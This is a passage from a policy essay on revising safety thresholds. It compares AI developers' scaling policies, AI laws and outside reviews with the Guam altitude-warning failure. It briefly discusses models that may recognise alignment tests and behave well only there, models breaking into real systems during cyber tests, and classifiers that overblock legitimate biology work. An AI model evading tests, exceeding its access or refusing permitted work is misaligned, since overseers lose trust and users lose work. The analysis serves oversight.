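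Neither procedure requires the company to show that the new criterion still detects what the old one detected. The board could approve a revision without seeing any case where the two versions give different results. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy depends on trust. This objection is slightly overstated because the board must approve changes, but no waiting period or outside consent is required.

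Both companies could usefully extend existing commitments or practices to thresholds. Anthropic has said it will strive not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. A similar promise for thresholds would make the board ask whether the old criterion was wrong or just inconvenient. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. It could do the same for each revised threshold.

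### What the laws ask for

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's approach to framework changes.

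The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must log how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. They must also assess whether the framework is adequate at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it. The Code also sets standards of rigour for model evaluations.

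California and New York thus require notice and reasons, but not evidence that the revised criterion still detects the hazard. The EU comes closer, because an assessment of adequacy could include such evidence and the AI Office can see the whole text. But the Code does not specifically require developers to run the old and new criteria on the same cases. Anthropic's explanation that it rewrote its biological threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" would probably count as a reason under any of these rules, although it contains no test result. Lawmakers could fix much of this problem by requiring developers to list in their justification the cases that the old criterion would have flagged and the new one would not.

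These duties may also miss the thresholds that matter most. Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside its legal one. A company could revise a threshold in its own policy without changing the document the law covers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticised Anthropic's separate compliance framework as weaker than its policy and lacking binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may be useful while the science is still developing, but it leaves the public with less assurance about models that a company uses only internally.

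### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic reports on its risks every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy, including the revised thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons, so an outside reviewer of the whole report would see the company's account of those revisions.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if the public version is heavily redacted and the report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. A revision that makes the threshold too hard to cross therefore also removes the compulsory review that might reveal the mistake. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

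METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had the internal report but no other evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. In a compulsory review, the policy would let reviewers publish what they liked, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information.

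For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had the private report and extensive other data, though Anthropic could redact what METR published. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the argument has gaps but cannot check whether the hidden evidence fills them. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not resolve the uncertainty.

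thezvi sums up METR's position that autumn as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. The two judgements are compatible. A model may be safe because it is not yet able to do serious harm, even if the tests for hidden misbehaviour are poor. But a developer will use the same method on the next, more capable model, when that other protection may have gone. Reviewers of a revised criterion should therefore give separate verdicts on the present risk and on the method.

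Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the risk report rests on several claims, including that its alignment assessment would probably have detected severe, pervasive misalignment. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a misaligned model recognised the assessment and behaved well in it, a clean result would add little support to the argument. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which may catch reasoning errors but cannot provide independent evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

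Preparing material for outside review can expose a missed detection. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

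Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding the four again was a useful but small test. With four detections out of four, the miss rate could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. The incidents were also not fully independent, because all four occurred in misconfigured tests from the same supplier. Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts the filter did not flag would be a better check for other kinds of incident.

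### A one-page change record

A reviewer needs to see what a revision gives up as well as why somebody wants it, and a one-page record is enough to show both. The example below is a record for the altitude warning at Guam, using facts that investigators established later. Nobody wrote such a record at the time, so the owner, expiry date and conditions for reopening are suggestions.

| Entry | What to write | Guam altitude warning |
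|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The dangerous condition, not the alarm | An aircraft flies into the ground or sea |
| Alarms removed | Their number, source and confirmed cause | All alerts within 54 nautical miles; number not recorded; probably low flight over hills during normal landings |
| Cases no longer covered | Every place, time or type of case that the change excludes | 96.4 per cent of the original area, including every approach to the airport |
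| Tests on known positives | Results for the old and new criteria on the same cases | None on record; a simulated descent into Nimitz Hill would set off the old warning but not the new one |
| Substitute protection | What will detect the excluded cases, and whether it leaves time to act | Equipment on the aircraft and a cruder, silent alert for controllers; nothing that gave controllers enough time |
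| Owner | One named person who must answer for the change | The manager of air traffic control at Guam |
| Expiry date | When the old criterion returns unless somebody renews the change | 90 days after the software enters service |
| Conditions for reopening | Events that require an immediate review | Loss of the glideslope, new software, a new terrain map, or any aircraft found dangerously low |

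The entry on cases no longer covered should have been enough to stop this change, because the warning would no longer work where aircraft have to come close to the ground. If the change had gone ahead anyway, its owner would have had to renew it nine times between May 1995 and May 1997. The loss of the glideslope on 7 July 1997, a month before the crash, would have required another review.

Renewal can become a habit, as it did when NASA's booster manager waived the same launch constraint flight after flight. Each renewal should require a new count of the suppressed alarms, a new test on known positives, and the signature of somebody other than the owner. If any of these is missing by the renewal date, the old criterion should return automatically.

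Anthropic's changelog for July 2026 supplies part of such a record. It describes a case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays flat, and explains why the revised research threshold excludes it. The responsible scaling officer is a natural owner. The changelog gives no results from applying the old and new wording to the same evidence, no expiry date for the exclusion, and no event that would reopen it. The end of a chip shortage would be an obvious reason to reopen it.

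### Why the old criterion should keep running

After a revision takes effect, a computer can keep applying the old criterion without sounding an alarm, and log each time it would have done so. This takes little work if the old readings are still available, and it preserves the cases reviewers most need to see, those that only the old criterion flags. Without this log, investigators can't sample the suppressed alarms, and after an accident they may not be able to tell whether the old criterion would have given a warning.

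The log also shows when conditions have changed, which the revised criterion might miss. Suppose a revision suppresses about 20 alarms a week, and inspections find them all false. If the number later rises to 60, something about the equipment or its use has changed, and the earlier inspections are no longer enough to show that the suppressed alarms are false.

A silent log at Guam could not have saved flight 801 by itself, because controllers would have had to act within about a minute, but it could have helped earlier. It would have collected about 16,000 alerts between February 1995 and the crash, assuming the rate of 18 nuisance alerts a day that the FAA counted after restoring the warning. Nobody would have read them all, but a computer could have picked out the flights that were below their permitted altitude. If there were any, the FAA would have had evidence that the ring was suppressing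 warnings of real danger.

Somebody has to read the log on a fixed schedule. The Washington Metro had a program that could find lost trains, but no record that anyone ran it each month as its developers advised. The log also needs its own tests, because a broken data feed can stop both the old and new criteria from triggering. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously missed. If a test message could have revealed the gap, sending one every month would have limited it to about a month.

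Old AI evaluations are harder to keep running than old alarms. They use computing power and staff time, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes one model from another. According to the same post, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research have reached this point. Even so, a developer can apply the old wording of a threshold to the evidence it already has. In each risk report, Anthropic could give its verdict under both the previous and current versions. Readers would then see whether a finding that the threshold wasn't crossed was due to the models or to the revision.

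### The cost of slow approval

The old criterion stays in force until this work is finished. Suppose the operators in the earlier example make their 10,000 checks every year and answer alarms in proportion to the share that are real. Delaying approval of revision B by a year would then leave about 0.7 more hazards without a response. If staff answer every alarm, the delay adds expense and work but no missed hazards, while approving revision A by mistake would add 2.5 missed hazards a year.

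False alarms can also drive users to a less careful competitor. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Amodei writes that Anthropic's biological classifiers block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models. He says that months of work have not solved the problem and that Anthropic will keep the strict setting because it wants to miss almost nothing. He was defending his company's record, but the problem he describes is real. If researchers move to a model with weaker safeguards, the strict classifier no longer protects against misuse by any of them.

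Approval should be quick for changes that can only make a criterion more sensitive, as long as staff can handle the extra alarms. GE Nuclear Energy advised plant owners in November 2002 to reconsider the narrow tolerance in their oscillation monitors, but Nine Mile Point was still using it in July 2003. Changes that raise a threshold, add a condition or exclude cases should wait for tests on known positives. If a nuisance alarm is too disruptive to leave on during testing, staff can suppress it for a few days while someone watches for the hazard another way.

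A careful revision can be quick. At Guam, the software entered service almost two years after it was written, and no one is known to have tested in that time which warnings the ring would suppress. After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the full warning in 17 days.
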